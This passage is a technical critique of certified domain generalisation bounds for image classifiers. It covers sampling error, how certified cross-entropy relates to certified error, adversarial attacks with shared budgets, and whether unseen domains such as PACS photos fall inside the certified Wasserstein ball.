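The simple limit M + ln K can also be useful at the scale of the published figures. For the seven classes of PACS, ln K is 1.95, which would be a moderate uncertainty for the G2DM model, whose certified loss is 11.23 at the distance of the photos. For the Wasserstein matching model on 30° digits, ln K is 2.30, which exceeds the certified loss of 1.87, so one would need the sharper formula. Both formulas require only the source feature vectors and the weights of the head. Without such a calculation, the published figures do not show how much the ascent missed.

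Hinge losses need no bracket. The exact formula for the ordinary hinge surrogate extends to the modified version, which is also a maximum of linear functions. For each wrong class k, let u_k = 1 + f_k − f_y. The modified loss is the largest of all the u_k and αu_k, so its surrogate is the largest of

u_k(z₀) + ‖w_k − w_y‖²/(4γ) and αu_k(z₀) + α²‖w_k − w_y‖²/(4γ)

Seven classes give only twelve numbers to compare. In the example with a lead of 1.1, the two numbers are the heights of the two peaks, 0.15 and −0.0075.

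### Sampling error

A bound computed from 1,000 images applies to distributions near those images. Extending it to distributions near the source domains requires allowing for sampling error, but Mehra and colleagues report no confidence interval.

For certified error the allowance is small. The surrogate always lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Suppose someone fixes the model and chooses γ using other data, then draws n new source pictures. With 95% confidence, the true average surrogate exceeds the sample average by at most

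√( ln 20 / (2n) )

For n = 1,000 this is 0.039, so a computed certified error of 30% becomes a guarantee of 33.9%.

For certified error, γ can be chosen on the same sample without invalidating this calculation. Normally it could not, because the search tends to pick a γ at which the sample underestimates the bound. Here, however, the average surrogate depends only on the share of source points within each distance of their nearest error, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the sampling error in all these shares at once. Its allowance is also 0.039, so the whole curve of certified error against distance is valid with that single allowance.

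The pictures must be ones the model did not train on. Mehra and colleagues hold out 10% of each source domain in PACS and VLCS. This gives about 630 held-out cartoons and sketches from PACS, and about 470 held-out pictures from Caltech101 and SUN09 in VLCS. The allowances for samples of these sizes are 0.049 and 0.056.

Cross-entropy is harder because it has no upper limit. Suppose one source picture in 2,000 has a surrogate of 400. Such pictures add 0.2 to the true average, but a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. No allowance computed from the sample alone can rule this out. Weber and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a loss with a known maximum. Cross-entropy can be given one by capping it, for example at 10. The capped surrogate lies between 0 and 10, and for a γ fixed beforehand the allowance is 0.39. The guarantee then applies to the capped loss, which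 does not reflect how far a picture's loss exceeds 10.

Mehra and colleagues cite a theorem by Sinha and colleagues to support the claim that reducing the worst-case loss on a training sample also reduces it for the true source distribution. But that theorem assumes a bounded loss, so it does not cover ordinary cross-entropy over all feature vectors.

Measuring robustness on training pictures can make a model look much more robust than it is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested UDR-AT, which trains a network against attacks derived from a Wasserstein ball around its training pictures. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on attacked test pictures peaked at 53.2% and fell to 46.6% by the end of training. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to sampling error, which this kind of training ignores. Their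 experiments used attacks on pixels, but the same concern applies to any worst-case loss computed on a model's training pictures.

Their remedy lets the attacker change the weights of the pictures as well as move them, within a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This halved the fall in accuracy, from 6.6 to 3.4 percentage points. They also prove that, with high probability, the true average loss stays below this enlarged worst-case loss on the training data. For the proof to say anything, the divergence limit must exceed

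N ln(4/δ) / n

where N is the number of balls of radius δ, with δ below 1, needed to cover the space of pictures. Liu and colleagues argue that N is manageable because CIFAR-10 pictures vary in only about 26 independent directions. But dividing each of 26 directions in two already gives 67 million regions. If N were that large, the limit would have to be above 1,800 for 50,000 training pictures, and their default is 0.1. The theorem therefore gives no usable guarantee at that setting, although the method does reduce overfitting in practice. Computing the certificate on held-out pictures is simpler and needs no covering argument.

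### The gap between certified and measured loss

Mehra and colleagues' certified losses are far above the measured ones for 45° digits and art paintings too.

| Training method | Unseen domain | Measured loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein matching | Digits at 45° | 1.21 | 3.76 |
| G2DM | Digits at 45° | 1.25 | 7.21 |
| Wasserstein matching | Art paintings | 0.82 | 2.63 |
| G2DM | Art paintings | 1.16 | 11.57 |

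They also compared the certified loss with the loss on artificial domains. For the Wasserstein matching model on Rotated MNIST, they degraded the source test digits with noise, blur, fog, shear and other corruptions at varying severity. They then attacked the digits with projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss step by step while keeping each change within a fixed size. One version of the attack changed pixels and the other changed feature vectors directly. The certified loss was well above the loss from every corruption and attack, even when the altered data stayed close to the sources.

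Part of the gap is expected, because PGD limits each vector's movement separately and Cert-DG limits only the average. If Cert-DG had moved every vector by about the same distance, its loss would be roughly the same as that of PGD on feature vectors. The certified figure is well above that, so at least some vectors probably moved much further than others, though the ascent may still have missed some high peaks.

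Mehra and colleagues attribute the gap to harmful distributions near the sources rather than to a loose certificate. This is largely right for distributions of feature vectors. When a Cert-DG run settles with m equal to ρ², the moved vectors form a distribution that lies in the ball and has the reported loss. The figure then cannot be higher than the worst case around the sample, though it may be lower. They accept that extra assumptions about unseen domains might give better certificates, but these would cover fewer kinds of shift.

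A user can measure tightness by reporting a lower and an upper bound together. Sinha and colleagues describe such a pair for a test set. The lower bound is the average loss when each picture moves by at most the radius in the way that raises the loss most, and the upper bound is the dual formula. Both bounds can be improved in representation space. Any set of moved vectors whose mean squared distance is at most ρ² gives a lower bound, including the vectors from Cert-DG, and the formula with ln Σ exp(a_j) gives an upper bound. A small gap between the two means the ascent has missed little. A large gap may come from either the ascent or the formula, and restarting the ascent from the best point for each class may narrow it.

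### Feature vectors that no image produces

Feature vectors that no image produces can make the bound loose but not invalid. For example, if the network applies a ReLU just before the linear head, every image has non-negative features, but Cert-DG may move a vector to a point where some features are negative.

In Mehra and colleagues' comparison on Rotated MNIST, searching over images gave nearly the same certified losses as searching over representation vectors. The image search changes pixels but still penalises movement in representation space. If it converges within the allowed distance, the result is a set of actual pixel arrays whose features lie in the ball and whose average loss equals the reported figure. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the high certified losses of these two models were not mainly due to vectors that no image produces.

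The same agreement is weak evidence that the figures are true upper bounds. Both searches use gradient ascent, so they could miss the same distant peaks, and the worst case over feature vectors could be well above both curves.

An array of pixels does not have to look like a digit, or like anything a camera would record. The comparison therefore still includes images that no natural domain would contain, even though it excludes vectors that no image can produce. Excluding these images as well would require a description of natural images, which is much harder to state than a distance.

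If the features come from a ReLU, one can at least exclude negative values without searching through the network. For each class j, the score gap minus the penalty for moving the features is then largest when each feature changes by its component of (w_j − w_y)/(2γ), with any negative result set to zero. Replacing a_j with this maximum still gives a true upper bound for every distribution of images in the ball, and the new bound is never higher than the old one.

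## Whether a lower certified loss means fewer errors

A certified loss limits the error rate only if it is small. When a network misclassifies a picture, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has at most one half. The cross-entropy loss of a wrong prediction is therefore at least ln 2, or 0.693. Averaging over any distribution in the ball gives

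error rate ≤ average loss / 0.693

The worst-case error rate is thus at most the certified loss divided by 0.693, provided the certified loss is a true upper bound. A certified loss of 0.069 guarantees an error rate of at most 10%, and one of 0.35 guarantees at most about 50%. A certified loss above 0.693 guarantees nothing about the error rate. For example, a model that assigns 49% probability to the correct class and 51% to another on every picture is always wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. Every certified loss in Mehra and colleagues' table of benchmark results is above 0.693.

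The conversion from loss to error rate is also loose for ordinary losses. The Wasserstein matching model has a loss of 0.35 on photos, which allows an error rate of up to 50%, but its actual error rate there is 8.5%.

A model can also have a high loss but make few errors. With K classes, a prediction can be right even if the correct class has a probability barely above 1/K, which gives a loss of almost ln K. On PACS, which has seven classes, a model with an average loss between 0.69 and 1.95 could have any error rate from 0 to 100%. A worst-case loss above ln K does require some mistakes, but a few very confident ones are enough, since one picture in 100 with a loss of 500 adds 5 to the average.

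The average ordinary hinge loss is an upper bound on the error rate, because the loss is at least 1 for every wrong prediction and never negative. The modified hinge loss used in Cert-DG does not give this bound, because it can be negative. With α = 0.1, a correct prediction with a lead of 11 has a loss of −1, which cancels a mistake with a loss of 1. A model that is wrong half the time can therefore have an average modified loss of zero.

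### When loss and error rank models alike

Certified loss could still be useful for choosing between models if it put them in the right order. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* contains a theorem on when this happens. Ranking by worst-case loss agrees with ranking by worst-case error, for every set of source pictures, every radius and every pair of classifiers, only if the loss on a picture with label y has the form

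b_y + a × (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right)

with a above zero. This is the 0/1 loss in all but name. The offsets b_y may differ between classes, but no mass changes class inside the ball, so they add the same amount to every model's loss. Cross-entropy and both hinge losses do not have this form, because they vary among correct predictions.

A small example with two classes and ten pictures shows why such variation matters. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 99% on six pictures and 40% on the other four. Model B gives it 60% on all ten. Model A makes four mistakes with an average loss of 0.37, while model B makes none with a loss of 0.51. The radius in this example is zero, but the proof extends it to any radius by placing the pictures far apart and keeping each model's scores constant in a wide region around each picture. An attacker can then move very little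 probability mass to where the scores differ, so model A still has the lower worst-case loss.

A model can also have a lower loss but make more errors because wrong predictions differ in how much they add to the loss. For example, a model that misclassifies six pictures, giving the correct class a probability of 49% each time, can have a lower loss than one that misclassifies four and gives the correct class 1%.

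The theorem shows only that some pairs of models end up in the wrong order. A second theorem in the paper concerns how wrong the order can be. Under cross-entropy, at any positive radius, a model with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case loss than one with almost none. (Robust accuracy is 100% minus the worst-case error.)

A model with a lower worst-case loss can make more errors. In an example with one source picture, two classes and a radius ρ, model A gives the correct class a probability near 1 up to a distance of 1.005ρ from the picture, and just under one half beyond that. An attacker can move 99% of the picture's probability mass just past that distance, because the mean squared distance moved, about 0.99 × 1.005²ρ², is just under the limit of ρ². Model A therefore has a worst-case error of 99%, but its worst-case loss is only 0.99 × 0.693 = 0.686. Model B gives the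 correct class a probability of 50.1% everywhere, so it is never wrong, yet its loss is higher, at 0.691.

The difference can be larger with more classes. With seven classes, model B could give the correct class a probability of 15% and each of the others about 14.2%. It would still never be wrong, and its loss would be 1.90.

Both theorems allow any classifier, including ones whose scores jump, as model A's do. The models that Cert-DG certifies have linear heads, which cannot produce such jumps, so the theorems do not show whether certified loss can misrank those models.

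### The effect of confidence under a linear head

The certified loss can change without any change in the number of errors, as an invented example shows. There are two classes and a linear head, every source vector is equally far from the decision boundary, and the correct class leads by 1. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the lead to 10 but leaves every prediction and every distance to the boundary the same. Cross-entropy does change when the scores are rescaled, as Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The duality formula gives the following figures.

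| Normalised distance | Worst-case error of both heads | Worst-case loss, lead of 1 | Worst-case loss, lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| 0.25 | 6.25% | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.69 | 2.50 |

The more confident head looks safer at distances below about 0.42 and less safe beyond that, although the two heads always make the same mistakes.

At a normalised distance of 1, the attacker does best against the confident head by moving a quarter of the vectors twice the distance to the boundary. This uses the whole budget, since ¼ × 2² = 1. The lead of 10 on those vectors becomes a deficit of 10, with a loss of about 10, so the average loss is about 2.5. Against the less confident head, the attacker does best by moving every vector exactly to the boundary, where the loss is 0.693. Under its own worst-case distribution, the confident head therefore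 has an error rate of 25%, while the less confident head has an error rate of 100%, counting ties as errors.

The ranking can also reverse when the heads differ in their errors, so that the head with the lower certified loss has the higher certified error. Suppose two heads use the same features and the radius is 1. The first has a lead of 1 and a boundary 1 unit away from every source vector. The second has a lead of 20 and a boundary 2 units away. The first has a worst-case error of 100% and a worst-case loss of 0.69. The second has a worst-case error of 25% but a worst-case loss of 1.25, because the attacker can move one sixteenth of the mass by 4 units and give it a loss of 20.

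Confidence may explain part of the difference in certified loss between G2DM and Wasserstein matching. G2DM's certified losses are about two to five times as high, which Mehra and colleagues attribute to the training objectives. Yet G2DM is more accurate on three of the four unseen domains in their table. Dividing the measured loss by the error rate roughly indicates how confident each model is when it is wrong.

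| Unseen domain | Accuracy, Wasserstein matching | Accuracy, G2DM | Loss per error, Wasserstein matching | Loss per error, G2DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at 30° | 92.1% | 93.9% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Digits at 45° | 65.6% | 70.6% | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Art paintings | 73.2% | 75.7% | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Photos | 91.6% | 89.6% | 4.1 | 4.3 |

G2DM has a higher loss per error on every domain, which suggests that it is more confident when it is wrong. This ratio is a crude measure of that confidence, because correct predictions also contribute to the loss. Accuracy on four domains does not show which model has the lower worst-case error. Comparing the two models' certified errors would be a direct test.

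### Attacks aimed at errors

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy may not cause an error even when one is possible. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two possible outputs for the same picture. With seven classes, one change to the picture leaves the correct class narrowly ahead with 15%, for a loss of 1.90, while another leaves it narrowly behind, with 49% against 51%, for a loss of 0.71. Maximising cross-entropy selects the first change, which causes no error. The loss from such a change can rise without limit as the number of classes grows.

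Bai and colleagues found a similar problem when all pictures share one budget. They attacked leading robust networks on CIFAR-10, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel value, with a radius of 8/255. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks, gives each picture its own limit, and it reduced average accuracy to 57.7%. A shared budget should lower accuracy further, but maximising cross-entropy left it at 61.3%, because the attack used some of the budget on pictures that the network already misclassified. Accuracy fell to 45.5% when Bai and colleagues used a loss that is zero for misclassified pictures and, for the others, depends on the lead of the correct class divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

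Very high confidence can also stop a gradient attack. When the correct class has a probability close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein observed this in a CIFAR-10 network, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack much more effective without changing the network's decisions. Cert-DG also uses gradients of cross-entropy. If they round to zero, the feature vectors do not move and the reported figure stays close to the loss on the sources. Overconfidence can therefore make a computed certificate too low, even though it tends to raise the true worst-case loss at larger distances.

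The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* avoids cross-entropy and works in two stages.

1. For each correctly classified picture, it searches for a nearby misclassified one. It takes the wrong classes with the highest scores and, for each, changes the picture in the direction that most raises that class's score relative to the correct class's. Once the prediction changes, it repeatedly halves the last step to get close to the boundary.
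2. A linear program decides how much of each picture's mass to move to the misclassified points, so that the error rate is as high as the shared budget allows.

The second stage solves the knapsack problem for certified error using distances found by search. The search may miss a closer error, so the resulting accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, not a guarantee.

The paper covers 18 networks, ten for CIFAR-10 and four each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table lists five of these networks and gives the lowest accuracy that any tested attack reached on each. The radius is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the shared budget limits the root mean square distance.

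| Network | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | With a limit for each picture | With a shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 42.57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% |

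On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Bai and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 46.71% under the same shared budget. Collecting more candidate points from that attack and redistributing the mass among them reduced accuracy to 31.42%, and the new search reduced it to 25.19%. The new search gave the lowest accuracy under this budget on all 18 networks. Much of the apparent robustness under the older attack was therefore due to the attack's weakness.

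Real models can also rank in opposite orders by worst-case error rate and worst-case loss. The paper compares the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks, maximising the error rate and cross-entropy separately over the same candidate points. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 but also a higher worst-case loss. This held whether the limit was on each picture, the average distance or the root mean square distance. Both quantities came from a search, so a better search could in principle change the order.

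The paper also gives a more extreme reversal for each of the eight pairs, using one unmodified picture as the whole source distribution. One network misclassifies the picture but has the lower cross-entropy, while the other is right on the picture and on every candidate point found. The pictures were hand-picked, so they show that trained networks can behave as the second theorem allows, but not how often they do. The reversal on the full test set is better evidence about choosing between models.

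### What normalised distance hides

Dividing distances by ρ_adv removes the arbitrary scale of a model's features, but it also removes the size of the model's margins, so every model has a certified error of 100% at a normalised distance of 1.

The certified error also has a minimum at shorter distances. At a normalised distance of r, an attacker can move a share r² of every source point's mass to its nearest error. The mean squared movement is then r²ρ_adv², which is exactly the budget. The optimal knapsack solution of Ho-Nguyen and Wright causes at least as much error, so the certified error is at least r². For any model, this is at least 25% at a normalised distance of 0.5 and at least 64% at 0.8. If the model already misclassifies a share e of the source points, the minimum rises to e + (1 − e)r².

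The certified error equals this minimum when all correctly classified points are equally far from an error. Any excess comes from differences between their distances. The five points from the earlier example have a certified error of 0.55 where r² is 0.26, because two of them lie much closer to an error than the rest.

Economists use the same curve, called a Lorenz curve, to describe inequality. It plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. Here squared distances replace incomes. For a model with no source errors, the certified error reaches 40% when r² equals the share of the total squared distance that comes from the closest 40% of points. Multiplying every distance by 100 would leave the curve unchanged.

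As a result, a model with wider margins can look worse. Suppose two heads use the same features and classify five source points correctly. Under head A, every point is 1 unit from an error. Under head B, one point is 1 unit away and the other four are 10 units away.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified error at an actual radius of 1 | 100% | 21% |
| ρ_adv | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Certified error at a normalised distance of 0.5 | 25% | 40% |

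Head B is at least as robust as head A at every actual radius. But its certified error is higher at every normalised distance between 0 and 1, because its four wide margins make the unit of distance nine times as large.

Normalising also affects certified cross-entropy. In the example with leads of 1 and 10, the worst-case losses depend only on the lead and the normalised distance, so moving the boundary 100 times further away without changing the leads would not change the losses. In that simple case, a plot of certified loss against normalised distance compares the models' confidence, not the width of their margins.

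Margins matter again if one evaluates each model at its own normalised distance from the same unseen domain, as Mehra and colleagues do in their benchmark table. If two heads share features, the one with wider margins has a shorter normalised distance to that domain. This comparison requires data from the domain. Without such data, one could divide distances by the spread of the source features instead, which keeps the relative size of the margins.

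### Reasons to keep cross-entropy

Gradient descent can train a network on cross-entropy but not on the 0/1 loss, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Mehra and colleagues chose cross-entropy for worst-case training because it is differentiable and because most deep networks perform better with it than with losses such as the hinge.

Minimising cross-entropy also has a theoretical justification. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the classification error, so a low enough value forces the error rate down. However, an attacker can raise this bound without causing more errors. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the highest wrong score minus the correct score, while the defender minimises cross-entropy on the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, this gave robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training.

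It also avoided the fall in robust accuracy that often occurs late in such training. Robey and colleagues attribute that fall to the attacker's use of cross-entropy, whereas Liu and colleagues attribute it to sampling error. Both could be partly right, since each group reduced the fall by making a different change.

Cross-entropy also penalises confident mistakes more than uncertain ones, while certified error counts them equally. Suppose two tumour classifiers are each wrong on 10% of scans. When the first is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of 1%, and these mistakes add 0.46 to its average loss. When the second is wrong, it gives the correct class 49%, and its mistakes add only 0.07. A hospital that refers uncertain cases to a doctor could catch the second classifier's mistakes but not the first's. For that hospital, a lower worst-case loss may be worth having even if the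 worst-case error is no lower.

The ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1, is a compromise between the two losses for training. It is never below the 0/1 loss, and the cap prevents one very confident mistake from dominating the average. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that minimising the worst-case error of a linear two-class classifier amounts to minimising a regularised ramp loss. The cap makes the loss non-convex, and so harder to optimise in principle. In their experiments, however, standard descent methods appeared to find the best solution, and the resulting classifier was more robust to mislabelled points than one trained with the hinge loss. They also prove that the problem has a single stationary point for certain spherically symmetric distributions. These results concern linear classifiers on fixed data, and a network that learns its features at the same time may behave differently.

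A model can be trained with one loss and certified with another. Certified error is easier to compute with a linear head, and it would show whether a high certified loss comes from many possible errors or from a few very confident ones. Mehra and colleagues compare training methods by certified cross-entropy and plot certified error for only one model, trained by Wasserstein matching on Rotated MNIST.

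## Whether unseen domains fall inside the certified ball

A valid bound at radius ρ applies only to domains within ρ of the sources, and showing that a domain is that close is harder than establishing the bound.

### Accuracy at equal distance

Mehra and colleagues plotted accuracy against distance in representation space for benchmark domains and for corrupted copies of the source pictures. Accuracy fell as distance grew, but it also varied at any given distance. For the G2DM model, it ranged from 75% to 90% at a normalised distance of about 1.2. Photos and art paintings lay at similar distances from the sources, yet accuracy on them differed by about 15 percentage points. Over a narrower range of distances, accuracy still varied by about 5 to 7 points.

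Mehra and colleagues treat this spread as a reason to certify. Many distributions at the same distance have very different losses, so good results on photos do not show how well the model would do on another domain equally far away. On this view, distance limits the worst-case loss rather than predicting the typical loss, so a loss far below the bound on one domain is not evidence against the bound.

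A critic could still object that the bound is too loose to be informative about the domains people meet. Every model's certified error is at least r² at a normalised distance of r, so no model can be guaranteed to make at most 25% errors on a domain more than 0.5 from the sources. The photos are at 1.2, where the certificate allows the G2DM model to misclassify all of them, although it classifies about 90% correctly. The bound is even looser in pixel space, where the digits rotated by 75° were at a normalised distance of about 5 but accuracy was about 95%. Measuring distance between features helps a great deal but, judging by the G2DM figures, not always enough.

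*Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, gives an example that supports the critic. One class lies on the left half of a line and the other on the right. The first class makes up 10% of the source domain and 90% of the new one. The two distributions are very different, yet a single threshold classifies both perfectly. The paper therefore proposes checking whether every classifier that is nearly optimal on the source is also nearly optimal on the new domain. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but it requires labelled data from the new domain, which a ball certificate does not need.

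### Different class proportions

The example also shows a weakness in the distance itself. Suppose dogs have feature 0 and horses have feature 10 in both domains, with the decision boundary at 5. The source is half dogs and half horses, while the new domain is 60% dogs and 40% horses. A tenth of the total mass must change from horses to dogs, so the distance is infinite under Mehra and colleagues' rule for labels. Yet each class looks the same in both domains, and the classifier makes no mistakes in either.

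*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025), a study of how to audit the fairness of classifiers, adds a formula for domains whose class proportions match. The squared distance is the average of the squared distances for the separate classes, weighted by class share. The paper's rule also keeps attributes such as gender fixed. Mehra and colleagues report finite distances for photos and art paintings, whose class proportions differ from those of the sources, so their computation must have balanced the classes or relaxed the rule.

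The simplest way to relax it is to give a label change a finite cost κ, in units of squared distance. Mehra and colleagues do this with κ = 2 in the training loss for Wasserstein matching. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) also uses a finite cost, but recommends an infinite one for users who are not worried about mislabelled data. A finite cost has the drawback of allowing relabelling again. In an experiment with handwritten 3s and 8s, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) computed worst-case distributions with κ at zero and at infinity. With κ at zero, some of the worst-case digits had the wrong label.

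When κ is finite, an attacker can turn a correctly classified point into an error by moving it a distance d or also by changing its label, so the transport cost is the smaller of d² and κ instead of d². In the earlier example with squared distances of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 9, setting κ to 2 raises the certified error at ρ² = 1 from 0.55 to 0.70.

The repair works badly with dogs and horses. A tenth of the mass must move 10 units and change its label, so the squared distance between the domains is 0.1 × (100 + κ). Creating an error requires a squared distance of 25 or κ per unit of mass, whichever is smaller.

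| Cost of a label change, κ | Squared distance to the new domain | Certified error at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 100% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Infinite | Infinite | 100% |

No other value of κ gives less than 50%, although the actual error is zero.

A better repair is to handle class proportions separately. One can reweight the source vectors so that their class proportions match those of the new domain, and draw the ball around the reweighted source. In the example the distance is then zero and so is the certified error. If π′(c) is the share of class c in the new domain and φ̄_c is the average surrogate over source vectors of class c, the bound for any γ is

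γρ² + Σ π′(c) φ̄_c

If the new class proportions are unknown, replacing the sum with the largest φ̄_c gives a bound that holds for any proportions. This bound may be much higher than the sum because it also covers a domain made up entirely of the hardest class.

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, also separate the two kinds of shift. Let π(c) be the share of class c in the source, R_c the source loss on that class and S the sensitivity of the loss to the features. Their theorem bounds the loss on the new domain by

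source loss + Σ |π′(c) − π(c)| R_c + S Σ π′(c) W₁(c)

where W₁(c) is the average distance that the features of class c must move between the domains. The first sum is the effect of class proportions and the second is the effect of changes within classes. Suppose the source loss is 0.1 on dogs and 0.3 on horses, with the same change from 50/50 to 60/40. The source loss is 0.20 and the first sum is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.04, so the bound is 0.24 if the features do not change. The actual loss is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, because horses, the harder class, have become rarer. Removing the absolute value signs gives 0.18 exactly, and the theorem remains true.

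The second sum is as loose as any other sensitivity bound. Yeom and colleagues then bound the distances in that sum by a training loss plus a measure of scatter plus the diameter of the feature space. The first two terms cannot be negative, and the average distance moved cannot exceed the diameter, so the bound holds for every network and does not show that reducing the training loss brings a new domain closer.

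### Distance without labels

Nobody can compute a new domain's distance before data from it arrive, and the first data usually have no labels. *Test-time Assessment of a Model's Performance on Unseen Domains via Optimal Transport* (Mehra, Zhang and Hamm, 2024) uses the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. It scores each match between a source picture and a new one by adding the distance between their features to the distance between the source label and the new picture's predicted class probabilities.

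For a fixed model, this measure tracked accuracy closely across unseen domains and their corrupted versions. The correlation was −0.93 on PACS and −0.80 on VLCS, compared with −0.39 and −0.34 for a measure based only on prediction uncertainty. These results are compatible with the finding that accuracy varies widely at a given distance. The corruptions came in five levels of severity, which probably raised distance and error together, and a strong correlation over a wide range of distances still allows accuracy to differ at any one distance. If accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of −0.93 leaves a standard deviation of 5.5 points around the trend line, and −0.80 leaves 9 points.

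The measure works as a warning signal but cannot show that a domain lies inside a certified ball. It rescales the features of the source and the new domain separately and does not square the distances, so its values are not comparable with ρ. The labels it uses may also be wrong. In choosing between network architectures on PACS, placing a very large weight on the labels weakened the correlation from −0.76 to −0.65.

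Predicted labels are least reliable when the model fails. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example. Each input is a point in a square, with two coordinates between −1 and 1, and its label depends on whether the second coordinate is positive. Source points lie only in the upper left and lower right quarters, so the first coordinate predicts the label perfectly, and a network may keep it and discard the second. In the new domain, points lie only in the lower left and upper right quarters. The first coordinate has the same distribution as before, but a network that discarded the second gets every point wrong.

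The distance between the two sets of features is zero when measured without labels or with the predicted ones. With the true labels, each class has to move by 1 unit. The root mean square distance of the source points from the boundary is √(1/3), or 0.58, and dividing by this gives a normalised distance of 1.73. The new domain therefore lies well outside any ball with a useful bound, so the certificate is not wrong, but finding this out requires the true labels.

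Ignoring labels cannot increase the distance between two domains, so if the distance computed from features alone exceeds ρ, the unseen domain is certainly outside the ball. If that distance is ρ or less, the domain could be inside or outside.

### Information that features discard

Training does little to make a network keep information that does not help it tell classes apart. If all the training pictures are X-rays, knowing that a picture is an X-ray does not help the network choose between diseases. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that if an idealised network is trained on a single domain and compresses its input as far as the task allows, it keeps no information about the domain. Real networks do not compress perfectly, but the effect can be large. A detector set to accept 95% of medical images also accepted about 53% of handwritten digits. A digit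 has no correct diagnosis, so no certificate for the medical classifier could apply to it, but the feature distances may not flag it.

Starting from a network pretrained on more varied images does not solve the problem. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), the same group fine-tuned one such network, DINOv2, on single domains. As training went on, its features varied along fewer directions, and its ability to detect foreign images tended to decline.

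Training on several domains may preserve more domain information. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on PACS and then fitted a linear model to predict each picture's domain from its features. The linear model was right 94.9% of the time on PACS and 66.7% on OfficeHome, another dataset with four domains. Ordinary training had left most of the domain information in the PACS features. Wasserstein matching, G2DM and CDAN try to remove differences between the source domains, so their features may contain less domain information.

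Closeness in features depends on what information the network keeps, so a user cannot describe the certified ball in everyday terms such as "photos taken in fog". If a domain is close when measured with its true labels, the guarantee holds however different its pictures look, but a user cannot judge that closeness from the pictures.

Features can also differ between domains in ways that do not affect predictions. Sevetlidis appended each picture's domain label to its feature vector and made the linear head ignore it, so every prediction stayed the same. The certified loss at each radius would also stay the same, since an attacker gains nothing by changing numbers that the head ignores. But the distance between domains can grow without limit. Suppose a new domain is 1 unit from the sources and ρ_adv is 1.95, as in the five-point example. Appending the domain labels multiplied by 10 raises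 the distance to √201, about 14.2, and the normalised distance from 0.51 to 7.3.

Measuring distance only in the feature directions that the head uses removes this effect. A prediction depends on differences between class scores, and with K classes these depend on at most K − 1 directions in feature space. For PACS, that is 6 of the 128 dimensions. Projecting all feature vectors onto those directions leaves the certified loss at each radius unchanged, because the worst-case perturbation has no component in any other direction. The projection can only bring a new domain closer, so the guarantee for that domain stays the same or improves. Mehra and colleagues measured distance in all 128 dimensions, so photos and art paintings may be closer in the relevant directions than they reported.

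### Estimating distance in many dimensions

Even with true labels, a distance computed from samples can be far from the true one. Suppose two separate samples of 1,000 points each come from the same Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The true distance is zero, but the computed distance is positive because each point has to be matched with a different point from the other sample. The table shows how far a typical point is from its nearest neighbour in the other sample.

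| Dimensions | Root mean square distance from the centre | Distance to the nearest of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 13 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 29 |

In 128 dimensions, two samples from the same distribution therefore appear to be at least about 13 units apart, which is more than the spread of the distribution itself. Adding data reduces this error very slowly. If the features vary in D directions, halving the error takes about 2ᴰ times as many points, which is 64 times as many for D = 6 and impossible in practice for D = 128.

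According to the table, reducing the features from 512 dimensions to 128, as Mehra and colleagues did, makes only a modest difference if the features vary equally in all directions. Real features vary much less evenly. Sevetlidis estimated that the 512 features of a PACS classifier vary in the equivalent of about 14 directions, which makes the problem less severe than in the table but does not remove it. Projecting onto the 6 directions that affect the head's predictions would reduce it further.

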